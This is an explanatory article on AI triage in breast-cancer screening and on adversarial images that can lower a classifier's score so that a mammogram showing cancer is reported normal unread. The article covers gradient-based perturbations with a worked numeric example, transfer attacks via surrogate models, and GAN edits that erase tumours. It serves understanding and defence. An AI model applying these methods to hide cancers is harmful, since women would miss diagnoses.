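# Adversarial images that could make breast-screening AI miss cancers, and how hospitals and regulators guard against them

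## How AI sorts mammograms before a radiologist sees them

Breast screening programmes invite women without symptoms for regular X-ray images of the breast, called mammograms, to find cancers while they are still small. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, the United Kingdom invites women aged 50 to 71 every three years and carries out about 2.1 million screens a year, and fewer than one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, therefore spend most of their screening hours on normal mammograms. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. This doubles the work, but programmes do it because two readers find more cancers than one.

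Radiologists are scarce, and screening programmes have begun to try artificial intelligence (AI) systems that score how suspicious each mammogram looks. AI pre-screening uses these scores to decide which mammograms radiologists read and how many radiologists read each one. In its most far-reaching form, called rule-out, the programme reports low-scoring exams as normal without a human reading them.

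An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives the wrong output. The alteration can be too small for a person to see. If it lowered the score of a mammogram that shows a cancer, a programme that uses rule-out could give the woman a normal result without a radiologist ever seeing the image. In other workflows the same low score would do less damage, because one or two radiologists still look at the image.

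### From the X-ray machine to the reading list

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes both the human and the software steps in Germany's screening programme. A radiographer takes two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle. In a modern hospital, the X-ray machine saves such images in DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, which keeps each picture together with details of the patient and the exam. The machine then sends the files to the PACS, the hospital's image archive. Where a programme uses AI, the software receives a copy of the files and returns a score based only on their contents.

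The software is usually a neural-network classifier, a long chain of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions that turns an image's pixel values into a single number. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled images until mammograms with cancer tend to produce high numbers and those without cancer low ones.

Vara, the commercial system in the German study, was trained and validated on more than 2 million images. It scores each image, takes into account any earlier mammograms of the same woman, and combines everything into one score for the exam between 0 (least suspicious) and 1 (most suspicious). The programme reports the exam as normal if *f*(*x*) < *t*, where *x* is the set of images, *f*(*x*) is the exam's score and *t* is the rule-out threshold.

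The vendor or the researchers usually choose the threshold *t*, using old exams with known outcomes. A higher threshold saves more reading but misses more cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, found that designs in which no human reads the lowest-risk exams reduced the number of exams radiologists read by 20% to 70%. One team in Malmö set its threshold in advance to exclude about half. That choice depends partly on staffing and can't be derived from the mathematics of the classifier.

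The result of the comparison goes to the reading list, the queue from which radiologists open exams. In ordinary German double reading, two radiologists work through that queue independently, and if at least one finds an exam suspicious, a consensus conference discusses it. British programmes use arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel decides. If the exam still looks suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging, and sometimes a biopsy. Among the 461,818 women whose exams Eisemann and colleagues analysed, about 118 in every 1,000 had their exams discussed at a consensus conference, 42 were recalled, 10 had a biopsy and 6 were diagnosed with breast cancer.

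Two rates measure the accuracy of screening. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening catches, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who correctly get a normal result. A false negative is an exam reported as normal although a cancer is present. False negatives can't be counted on the day of the exam because they surface later, some of them as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. Human readers produce false negatives too. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that 20–30% of interval cancers were already detectable on the preceding mammogram. Any AI workflow should therefore be compared with the record of human readers rather than with a perfect reader.

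### Workflows that keep a human reader

Four large European studies, ScreenTrustCAD and MASAI in Sweden, PRAIM in Germany and AITIC in Spain, each tested a different way of using the score. The main difference for safety is what happens to exams with low scores.

| Workflow | What happens to a low-score exam | Radiologists who read it | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second reader | One radiologist reads it; if she disagrees with the AI, other humans decide | 1 | ScreenTrustCAD |
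| One reader instead of two | One radiologist reads it | 1 | MASAI |
| Normal tag with safety net | Two radiologists read it, and one or both can see the tag | 2 | PRAIM |
| Rule-out | The programme reports it as normal | 0 | AITIC |

When AI replaces the second reader, the software and one radiologist each assess the exam. If the software gives a low score to an exam with a visible cancer, one of the two chances to catch it is lost. ScreenTrustCAD tested this arrangement on about 55,600 women. Sossavi and colleagues report that AI and one radiologist detected 4.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 4.5 for two radiologists, at a slightly lower recall rate (2.8% against 2.9%).

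Using AI as the second reader reduces the number of human readings, but extra arbitrations offset some of the labour saved. At the two centres in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, human screen readings fell by 46%, while arbitrations rose by 53%. Readings fell by slightly less than half because the software excluded 8.7% of exams, which still needed two human readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports similar results, with 46.4% fewer human readings and 60.3% more arbitration readings.

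Some programmes have added AI without replacing any human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes one example, the GEMINI study, in which the software flagged 1,345 exams for an additional human review. Radiologists recalled 55 of those women and found 11 cancers. An exam with a low AI score keeps the result the radiologists already gave it, so an attacker who lowered the score could only suppress the extra alert.

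In the MASAI trial, the software scored exams from 1 to 10 by risk, with each score covering about a tenth of exams. Two radiologists read each exam that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas. Because about nine in ten exams had a single reader, the expected reduction in readings was about 45% compared with having two radiologists read every exam, and the actual reduction was 44%, according to ecancer.

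*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. It is the best evidence on AI pre-screening so far, because the researchers assigned women to the two groups at random and then waited to see which cancers screening had missed. Interval cancers appeared in 82 of 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 of 52,872 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). Screening had caught 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. Sensitivity was therefore 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without it (262 of 355). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

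MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, here 20%. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just inside the margin, so AI-supported reading met the trial's non-inferiority criterion. But the interval also includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference, and the trial did not establish ecancer's claim that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing professionals, since the workflow still needs at least one radiologist for every exam.

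In the PRAIM study, Vara's software tagged the exams it scored as least suspicious as "normal" in the reading list, but radiologists still read them. A second model served as a safety net. If a radiologist judged an exam unsuspicious but the model rated it highly suspicious, it showed an alert marking the suspicious region, which the radiologist could accept or reject. The study ran at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023 with 119 radiologists, and 260,739 of the women had at least one reader who used the AI software. After statistical adjustment, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that chance could explain.

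The result depends heavily on the adjustment. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to open the AI viewer, and some got into the habit of using it to read exams tagged normal, then switching to their usual software for the harder ones. This left the AI group with easier exams, so the researchers had to abandon their original analysis plan. They reweighted the data based on how likely each exam was to be in the AI group, given its readers and its tag, and ran several checks that supported the result. Because the study was observational, its estimate deserves less confidence than one from a randomised study of the same size.

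The results for exams tagged as normal are more informative about rule-out. In the AI group, the software gave this tag, its least suspicious class, to 154,891 exams. Radiologists still sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference, recalled 1,905 women and found cancer in 20. The safety net, which led to 204 diagnoses in the same group, cannot help in such cases because it is triggered only when the software rates an exam as highly suspicious.

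A tag also changes how radiologists read an exam. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged exams and 30 seconds for exams with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of that gap is appropriate, because easy exams take less time. But radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among 107,164 exams that the software had classed as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. The counts are small and unadjusted, and some control readers had seen the tag in the reading list before they changed software, so the difference doesn't prove that tags make radiologists less attentive. It is still a reason to doubt that a quick look at an exam already marked normal is as useful as an independent reading.

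### AITIC and the exams that nobody reads

A programme that starts from double reading can cut its readings by at most half if every exam keeps one human reader. Rule-out removes both readers from an exam, so it can cut readings further, which explains much of its appeal.

The AITIC trial is the main prospective test of this kind of triage. Esperanza Elías-Cabot, of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, and her colleagues reported it in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Between March 2022 and January 2024 they enrolled 31,301 women at routine screening. The trial used a paired design, applying two reading strategies in parallel to the same exams. One was standard double reading, in which neither radiologist knew the other's opinion. In the other, the programme counted exams as normal if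 the AI classified them as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The software was Transpara 1.7, and the exams included both two-dimensional mammograms and digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a layered, nearly three-dimensional picture.

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, a relative increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), or roughly 30 more cancers in a group of this size. The recall rate also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%, which means more than 200 additional women were called back.

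AITIC succeeded on workload and detection, but the rise in recall was not acceptable by the trial's own standard. According to the abstract of the *Nature Medicine* paper, recall "was not noninferior" and was 14.8% higher, with a confidence interval from 9.0% to 20.6%. Allegretto wrote in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recall achieved non-inferiority, but the abstract is the researchers' own account and takes precedence.

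The averages also combine different results from the two imaging techniques. With two-dimensional mammography, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recall by 1.3%. With tomosynthesis, both stayed about the same. Workload fell by similar amounts, 62.1% with two-dimensional mammography and 65.5% with tomosynthesis.

The higher detection rate is a net figure, so a programme can find more cancers overall while some women lose a diagnosis that a radiologist would have made. The AI strategy left about two-thirds of exams unread and gave radiologists AI support on the remaining third, and extra cancers found in the second group can outweigh cancers missed in the first. In the Malmö simulation that Sossavi and colleagues include, leaving the lower half of exams unread reduced detection from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000, or by nearly 5%. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*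 (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study in which a similar strategy would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In PRAIM's AI group, the 20 cancers among tagged exams were 1.2% of all those detected. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the tagged exams, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group and recall was 15.0% lower.

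Because AITIC used a paired design, with standard double reading running alongside the AI strategy, radiologists did look at the low-score exams. This protected the women in the trial, who never depended on the software alone, and let the researchers compare both strategies on identical exams. In routine rule-out, no radiologist would read the low-score exams, so a cancer in one of them would be found only through symptoms, a later screen or some other examination. Unlike MASAI's count of interval cancers, AITIC's primary outcomes of workload, detection and recall do not capture cancers that both strategies missed.

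### Routine use and trials in late 2026

AI is already part of routine breast screening in some places. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that several programmes in Sweden and Denmark have adopted it, largely because they lack staff, but does not specify the workflow each one uses. The German sites in PRAIM used a commercially available product within the national programme. *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI workflow in use across the United States. American screening normally relies on a single reader, so removing that reader would leave an exam with no radiologist review.

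The United Kingdom is still at the trial stage. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* reports that the country's EDITH study started recruiting in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites, on 23 November 2026. More sites are due to follow over the coming months, and nearly 700,000 women are expected to take part over three years. The study started later than planned. BBC News' *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* had announced an April start with five AI platforms, but the investigators now say they have tested four systems for accuracy.

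The trial's entry in the ISRCTN public registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes three arms. Each centre allocates them by clinic day. The first arm is ordinary double reading, and in the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI scores each exam before any human reads it. Exams with a low likelihood of cancer then go to one reader, those with a high likelihood go to two, and those with a very high likelihood always go to arbitration. At least one human reads every exam in all three arms, and exams that the software cannot process, for instance because of breast implants, go back to two human readers.

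EDITH's limit is 2 additional recalls per 1,000 women. Recalls in AITIC rose by about 7 per 1,000, so the Spanish workflow would have exceeded the British limit, although the two programmes have different baseline recall rates. The final EDITH analysis will also include interval cancers, after more than three years of follow-up or a second round of screening.

There is much less evidence for rule-out than for workflows in which a human reads every exam. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies published up to the end of 2025 and concluded that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and a triage tool, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. It also found that accuracy varied so much between studies that a programme cannot assume a published figure will hold for its own population. AITIC,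 which appeared after the review's search closed, strengthens the case for rule-out, but it is a single trial of one AI product in one country, and its investigators called for more work on the legal and safety questions of leaving low-risk exams unread. EDITH will not supply that work, because a human reads every exam in all of its arms.

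## How a small change to an image can hide a tumour from a classifier

To get an exam with a visible cancer through rule-out unread, an attacker only has to bring its score *f*(*x*) below the threshold *t*. An adversarial image does so with a limited change to the pixels, which makes it the solution to a constrained problem. Given the exam *x*, find a change *d* such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) < *t*, and |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every pixel *i*.

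Here *d* is the perturbation, with one number for each pixel, and *e* is the perturbation budget. The perturbed image must also be valid, so no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, use a form more common in research, which is to find the change within the budget that makes the classifier's error largest. For an exam with cancer and a classifier with two possible answers, the error is largest when the score is lowest, so both forms lead to the same image. Researchers usually count an attack as successful when the classifier's answer flips, but the score may have to fall much further to reach a rule-out threshold.

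The meaning of a budget depends on how the change is measured. The formula above caps the change to any single pixel. Another common measure is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

### Adding up a million small changes

The gradient of a classifier's score at a given image is a list of slopes, one per pixel. Each slope measures how fast the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. Developers routinely compute gradients during training to find how the error changes with each weight, and the same calculation yields the slopes for the pixels. If every pixel may change by at most *e*, darkening each pixel with a positive slope by *e* and brightening each pixel with a negative slope by *e* lowers the score most steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial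 Examples*, used this rule to produce adversarial images quickly and to explain why such images exist.

The argument is easiest to follow in a toy model, a linear classifier that reads one million pixels, each scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, which is either 0.001 or −0.001, and adds up the products. TheTOTAL is the log-odds of cancer, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of cancer. In this example, an exam with a cancer starts at log-odds of 2.0, a probability of 0.88. The rule-out threshold is a probability of 0.05, or log-odds of −2.94, so the log-odds have to fall by 4.94 for the classifier to miss the cancer.

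In a linear model, the slopes are the weights. Moving one pixel by *e* in the right direction lowers the log-odds by 0.001 × *e*, and moving all million pixels lowers them by 1,000 × *e*. A change of 0.00494 per pixel is therefore enough, which is about half a percent of the brightness range, or about 20 levels in an image with 4,096 levels of grey. Getting the probability below 0.5, where a classifier's answer usually flips, would take only 0.002 per pixel. A published success rate based on flipped answers can therefore overstate how often the same attack would get an exam past a strict rule-out threshold.

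Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Each pixel still shifts the log-odds by about 0.000005, but in a random direction, so most of the shifts cancel. The size of the total shift typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels, *n*, so a million pixels have the effect of about a thousand shifts in one direction. The log-odds move by about 0.005 and the probability stays at 0.88. The effect of coordinated changes grows with *n* itself, which makes them a thousand times as effective for a million pixels, and the advantage widens as images get larger. To have the same effect, random noise would have to change each pixel by nearly five times the whole range from black to white.

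Goodfellow and colleagues tried the coordinated change on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The images had fewer than a thousand pixels, so the researchers let each pixel change by a large amount, up to a quarter of the brightness range.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, compared adversarial noise on medical images with the same noise shuffled among the pixels, which preserves the amount of noise but destroys its pattern. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). For chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.75 on clean images, 0.75 with shuffled noise and 0.55 with the original noise. For photographs of the retina,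 the figures were 0.86, 0.85 and 0.44. Larger amounts of shuffled noise reduced the retinal classifier's performance somewhat, so the amount of noise can matter too.

### Where real networks depart from the toy

The usual kind of neural network is piecewise linear, so a perturbation can move an image from one linear piece into another, where the gradient is different. Attackers therefore take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. When changes to the image were held to the same very small limit, a single-step attack cut the accuracy of Ma and colleagues' two-class chest X-ray model from 94% to 16%, and attacks with repeated steps cut it to below 2%.

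The toy also differs from real classifiers in other ways that make it too easy to fool. Much of a mammogram is black background, where pixels can't go any darker. Models also often shrink the image before they analyse it. In *Longitudinal Mammogram Exam-based Breast Cancer Diagnosis Models*, Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2024) attacked classifiers that took images of 350 by 400 pixels, or 140,000 pixels in total. With the toy's weights, an image of that size would need a change seven times as large per pixel, although a model with fewer pixels would probably learn larger weights. A screening exam also contains four images, so an attacker might have to alter more than one to lower the combined score. The figure of 20 grey levels illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real product.

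### Faint noise and edited tumours

The toy attack changes every pixel a little, and the tumour looks the same to a person. An attacker can instead replace the lesion with healthy-looking tissue. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* tested a similar attack using a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic images by competing with a second model trained to spot the fakes. The network altered the parts of mammograms that matter for diagnosis. The altered images fooled an AI diagnosis model, and radiologists who looked for them often missed them.

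The two kinds of change can have nearly the same straight-line distance but alter individual pixels by very different amounts. The toy perturbation has a distance of 4.94. Turning a patch of 25 white pixels black has a distance of 5, but it changes each of those pixels 200 times as much as the toy perturbation changes any pixel. A test or guarantee that allows only a small change per pixel therefore does not cover editing.

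For a screening programme, the more important difference is whether a radiologist can still see the cancer. Faint noise does not change the radiologist's chance of seeing it. If someone has removed the tumour from the image, the radiologist cannot see it either, and the classifier's low score is in a sense correct for the altered image, even though the woman has cancer. Under rule-out, no radiologist reads the mammograms that the software scores as low risk, so faint noise is enough for an attacker to make the programme miss a cancer.

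In 2020, Bortsova and colleagues thought attackers were more likely to use noise than edited images, because realistic edits are hard to make and the methods for making them need large training sets. Image generators have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement deserves less weight today.

Whether the noise is too faint to see depends on the type of image. When Bortsova and colleagues changed pixels by up to 1% of the brightness range, the change was subtle but visible on chest X-rays and almost imperceptible on retinal photographs and tissue slides. They judged this by eye, comparing the original and altered images side by side, but a radiologist at work would have no original for comparison. Simple statistics may also miss the change. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), which used CT scans of a test object instead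 of patients, successful attacks consistently shifted certain texture measurements but left most statistics of the whole image stable.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that rotating an image to a carefully chosen angle can also be enough to fool a classifier. The rotation moves every pixel but adds no noise and removes nothing from the picture.

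### Attacks with and without the model's parameters

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can compute its gradient directly. An attacker without that access, in a black-box attack, has two main options. One is to submit altered images to the model and watch how the scores change. The other is to train a separate model for the same task, called a surrogate, and compute a perturbation on it that may also work on the target. A perturbation that works on both is said to transfer. Bortsova and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most realistic scenario for medical systems, and they studied the version in which the attacker can't query the target at all.

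The toy model shows why a perturbation made for one classifier can partly transfer to another. Suppose a second linear classifier has weights of the same size, and their signs match the first model's on 60% of the pixels. The changes to 600,000 pixels then lower the second model's log-odds, and the changes to the other 400,000 raise them. The net fall is a fifth of 4.94, or about 1. That would not get the exam below the threshold, but it is still 200 times the effect of random noise. Models that learn the same task from similar images are likely to agree on these signs more often than chance.

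Bortsova and colleagues measured how much the similarity of the two models matters. They trained some networks on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, before training them on medical images. Others started from random weights. The table gives the target's AUC when both models started the same way and had the same training data.

| Target and surrogate | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Tissue slides |
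|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pre-trained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both random start, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random start, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The attack was weaker in every case when the surrogate and the target had different architectures. Shared pre-training strengthened the attack on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, where pre-training had also improved the classifier, but weakened the attack on tissue slides, where it had not. Transfer also dropped substantially when the surrogate had the target's architecture but had trained on a different half of the same dataset. These results suggest that attacks would transfer less well to a commercial system trained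 on private mammograms, because an attacker's surrogate would have different training data and probably a different architecture. None of the experiments used a commercial product.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with mammograms. Most of their attacks drove the surrogate's AUC to zero, meaning it scored every cancer below every healthy exam. The target's AUC mostly stayed around 0.3, or between about 0.42 and 0.55 when the surrogate had a different architecture. These attacks also raised the scores of healthy exams, and AUC doesn't measure how many cancers would have fallen below a rule-out threshold.

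An attacker who relies on transfer also can't be sure in advance that a given image will work. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights, with the same architecture and training data, and found noticeable differences in how well their adversarial images transferred. However, one obstacle known from photographs doesn't apply to a screening classifier that answers only "cancer" or "no cancer". *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, reports that attacks designed to produce one particular wrong label rarely transfer with that label intact, but with only two possible answers, any wrong label is the one the attacker intended.

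### Competing explanations

Researchers still disagree about why trained networks have this weakness. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews the main proposals. The discoverers of the problem suspected that adversarial images lie in rare "pockets" that ordinary data almost never reach. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that near-linear behaviour over many pixels is enough to produce the effect without such pockets.

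The linear account has two difficulties. First, the review notes that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples, so a large number of pixels can't fully explain them. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a change can fool a linear classifier without altering the true answer if the image lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one, or if the two boundaries run at a large angle to each other. How well the weights match the real signal therefore matters too. Second, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the output of networks along straight lines from an image and found it considerably less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Under the linear account, the image and its adversarial version should lie on the same linear piece, but they did not. The toy model is still useful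 for understanding how small changes add up, although it poorly describes how a deep network's output varies between the two images.

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that this vulnerability comes partly from the data. Images contain patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested this on five sets of medical images. They altered each training image so that a first network classified it as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the images would look unchanged and the labels wrong. They trained a second network only on these images and tested it on normal ones with correct labels. It reached 82% accuracy at detecting pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%, and 59%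 on a nine-class set of tissue images, where guessing gives 11%. It could only have learned this from the easily reversed patterns, because nothing else in the training images matched the labels.

This is strong evidence that such patterns exist in medical images and are useful. It also suggests why the weakness is hard to remove through training. A network that stops using the fragile patterns becomes less accurate on ordinary images (accuracy fell from 89% to 76% on the tissue set). The images were only 32 by 32 pixels and included no mammograms, but *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Hao, Arefan and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method for mammogram classifiers based on a related idea.

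A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the overlaps do little harm. An attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their overlaps add up on the one that decides the answer, much as the pixels do in the toy model. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small models that had to represent 100 features with 20 internal units. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training (training on adversarial images with their correct labels) reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure.

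The last two explanations may be parts of the same one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient for the weakness but not necessary. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less overlap. When the researchers tested this on a synthetic dataset whose fragile features they had fixed in advance, the network dropped exactly those features. But Gorton and Lewis write that no explanation is widely accepted. None of the explanations lets a hospital or a regulator work out from a product's design how easily someone could fool it, so they would have to measure that on the product itself.

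### Are medical images more susceptible than photographs?

Ma and colleagues say that classifiers of medical images can be fooled by smaller changes than classifiers of everyday photographs. Their stronger attacks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images nearly always succeeded when each pixel could change by less than 1/255 of its full range, roughly one grey level in an 8-bit image. For everyday photographs, they cite a per-pixel limit of more than 8/255.

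The two figures can't be compared directly, because the one for photographs comes from attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label, whereas Ma and colleagues accepted any wrong label. With a photograph classifier that has hundreds of labels, producing any wrong label is much easier than producing a particular one. Goodfellow and colleagues had already changed a network's label for a photograph with a perturbation the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. That was a single demonstration, but it shows that attacks on photographs don't always need a large change either.

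Ma and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference they report. Biological texture gives some medical images large areas where the slopes are steep. They think the more important reason is that developers use networks designed for thousands of kinds of everyday object on much simpler medical questions, and such oversized networks react sharply to small changes. Their plots of the error around sample images fit this explanation. If it is right, the choice of network contributes to the susceptibility at least as much as the medical images do, and a classifier designed for mammography might not share it.

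Their images included no mammograms, and they shrank every image to the size of a typical photograph, so they could not have detected any effect of a mammogram's higher resolution. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) repeats the claim that medical models are more vulnerable, but its experiments compared medical images only with one another. Under the same budget, accuracy fell from 92% to 8% for brain MRI and from 75% to 26% for chest CT, with mammography close to CT. Medical classifiers without special defences are clearly easy to fool, but it remains unproven that they are easier to fool than photograph classifiers.

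### New scanners, dense tissue and deliberate changes

Classifiers can also fail with no attacker involved. A new scanner may produce images that differ in contrast or sharpness from those the model was trained on. Dense breast tissue can hide a cancer from both the software and the radiologist, because dense tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram. Faint adversarial noise, by contrast, leaves the cancer visible to a person.

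In the toy model, the effect of a scanner change falls between those of random noise and an attack. Suppose that 51% of the weights are positive and a new machine makes every pixel darker by 0.00494. Most of the pixels' effects cancel, and the log-odds fall by 0.1. If the machine darkens every pixel by a tenth of the brightness range, the log-odds fall by 2, which is serious but leaves the exam above the threshold. A natural change can do harm when it is large and happens to line up with the weights, but unlike an attack, it isn't designed to push the exam below the threshold.

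The two kinds of failure also need different tests. To estimate how often a new scanner or dense tissue causes errors, a programme can run the software on a large enough sample of such exams. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes a standard set of natural corruptions for this purpose. Sampling can't measure the risk from adversarial images because, as Finlayson and colleagues stress, adversarial noise almost never arises by chance. Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier, for example, was right on 94% of ordinary test images but on none of them after the stronger attacks.

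The causes partly overlap. Mouton and colleagues tested their networks on images with altered contrast, blur, noise or compression. The networks that relied on fragile patterns did badly, while those with adversarial training did better on four of the five datasets. On retinal scans, accuracy under these corruptions was 61% with adversarial training and 28% without. The corruptions were artificial, and the researchers did not test images from an independent source, such as another hospital with its own scanners.

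## What the experiments on mammograms found

Studies of adversarial attacks on mammogram classifiers are scarce, as Hao and colleagues noted in 2024. They considered breast images a harder subject than most because the signs of cancer can be subtle and varied. The most detailed experiment used edited tumours. A University of Pittsburgh team published it in 2021 as *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*.

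### Erasing and adding tumours

The Pittsburgh researchers had 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women screened between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of the women, and the other 918 had stayed free of it for at least a year. The researchers trained their classifier on images from 80% of the women, used another 10% to check it during development, and kept the last 10% for testing. The classifier had an AUC of 0.82 on the test set, which contained 74 images with cancer and 364 without.

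The researchers then trained two image generators, one to make images with cancer look healthy and the other to add signs of cancer to healthy images. The training penalised changes to the rest of the picture, so that an edited mammogram would still resemble the original.

At a cutoff score of 0.5, the classifier recognised 44 of the 74 cancer images. After one generator edited those 44, the classifier called 42 of them (95.5%) negative. It had also classified 319 of the 364 healthy images correctly, and after the other generator added a tumour to each, it called 209 of them (65.5%) positive. In total, the edits changed the classifier's answer on 251 of the 363 images it had first classified correctly, or 69.1%. The paper's abstract gives this figure, and UPMC (2021), the medical centre that supplied the images, repeated it in a press release.

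The relevant figure for missed cancers is the 95.5% success rate for erasing tumours. The overall rate of 69.1% combines two attacks with very different consequences. Adding a tumour leads to a needless recall, while erasing one can mean a woman with cancer is sent home. Because 88% of the 363 images were healthy, the overall rate mostly reflects false alarms. With equal numbers of healthy and cancerous images, it would have been about 80%.

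The attack worked on 42 of 44 cancer images, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99%. Even that is probably too narrow, because two views of the same tumour are not independent tests. The researchers used only the affected breast of each woman with cancer, in up to two views, so the 74 test images probably came from about 37 women. At a lower resolution, 1024 by 832 pixels instead of 1728 by 1408, the attack worked on 38 of 43 cancer images, or 88.4%. The difference between the two resolutions could easily be due to chance.

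The classifier's results on unedited images help to explain why erasing tumours worked better than adding them. It labelled 87.6% of real healthy images negative, compared with 95.5% of images with the cancer erased. It labelled 59.5% of real cancers positive, compared with 65.5% of healthy images with an added tumour. Edited images were thus given the intended label about as often as real ones, and the classifier's tendency to label images negative may account for most of the difference between the two attacks.

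It is less clear what in the edited images changed the score. The generator that erased tumours trained against a second network, which started as a copy of the classifier under attack. As well as removing the tumour, the generator could therefore have learned to add faint patterns that affect this particular classifier, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Removing the tumour should fool almost any classifier, but patterns tuned to one model might not affect another.

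### Radiologists looking for fakes

The Pittsburgh team also recruited five breast radiologists, whose breast-imaging experience ranged from less than a year to 14 years. Each looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and labelled every one as real, not real or unsure. They then had a teaching session, in which they studied 100 examples, each showing an original image, its altered version and the difference between the two. Afterwards they judged 440 new images, half of them altered. The table gives each radiologist's results before and after the teaching.

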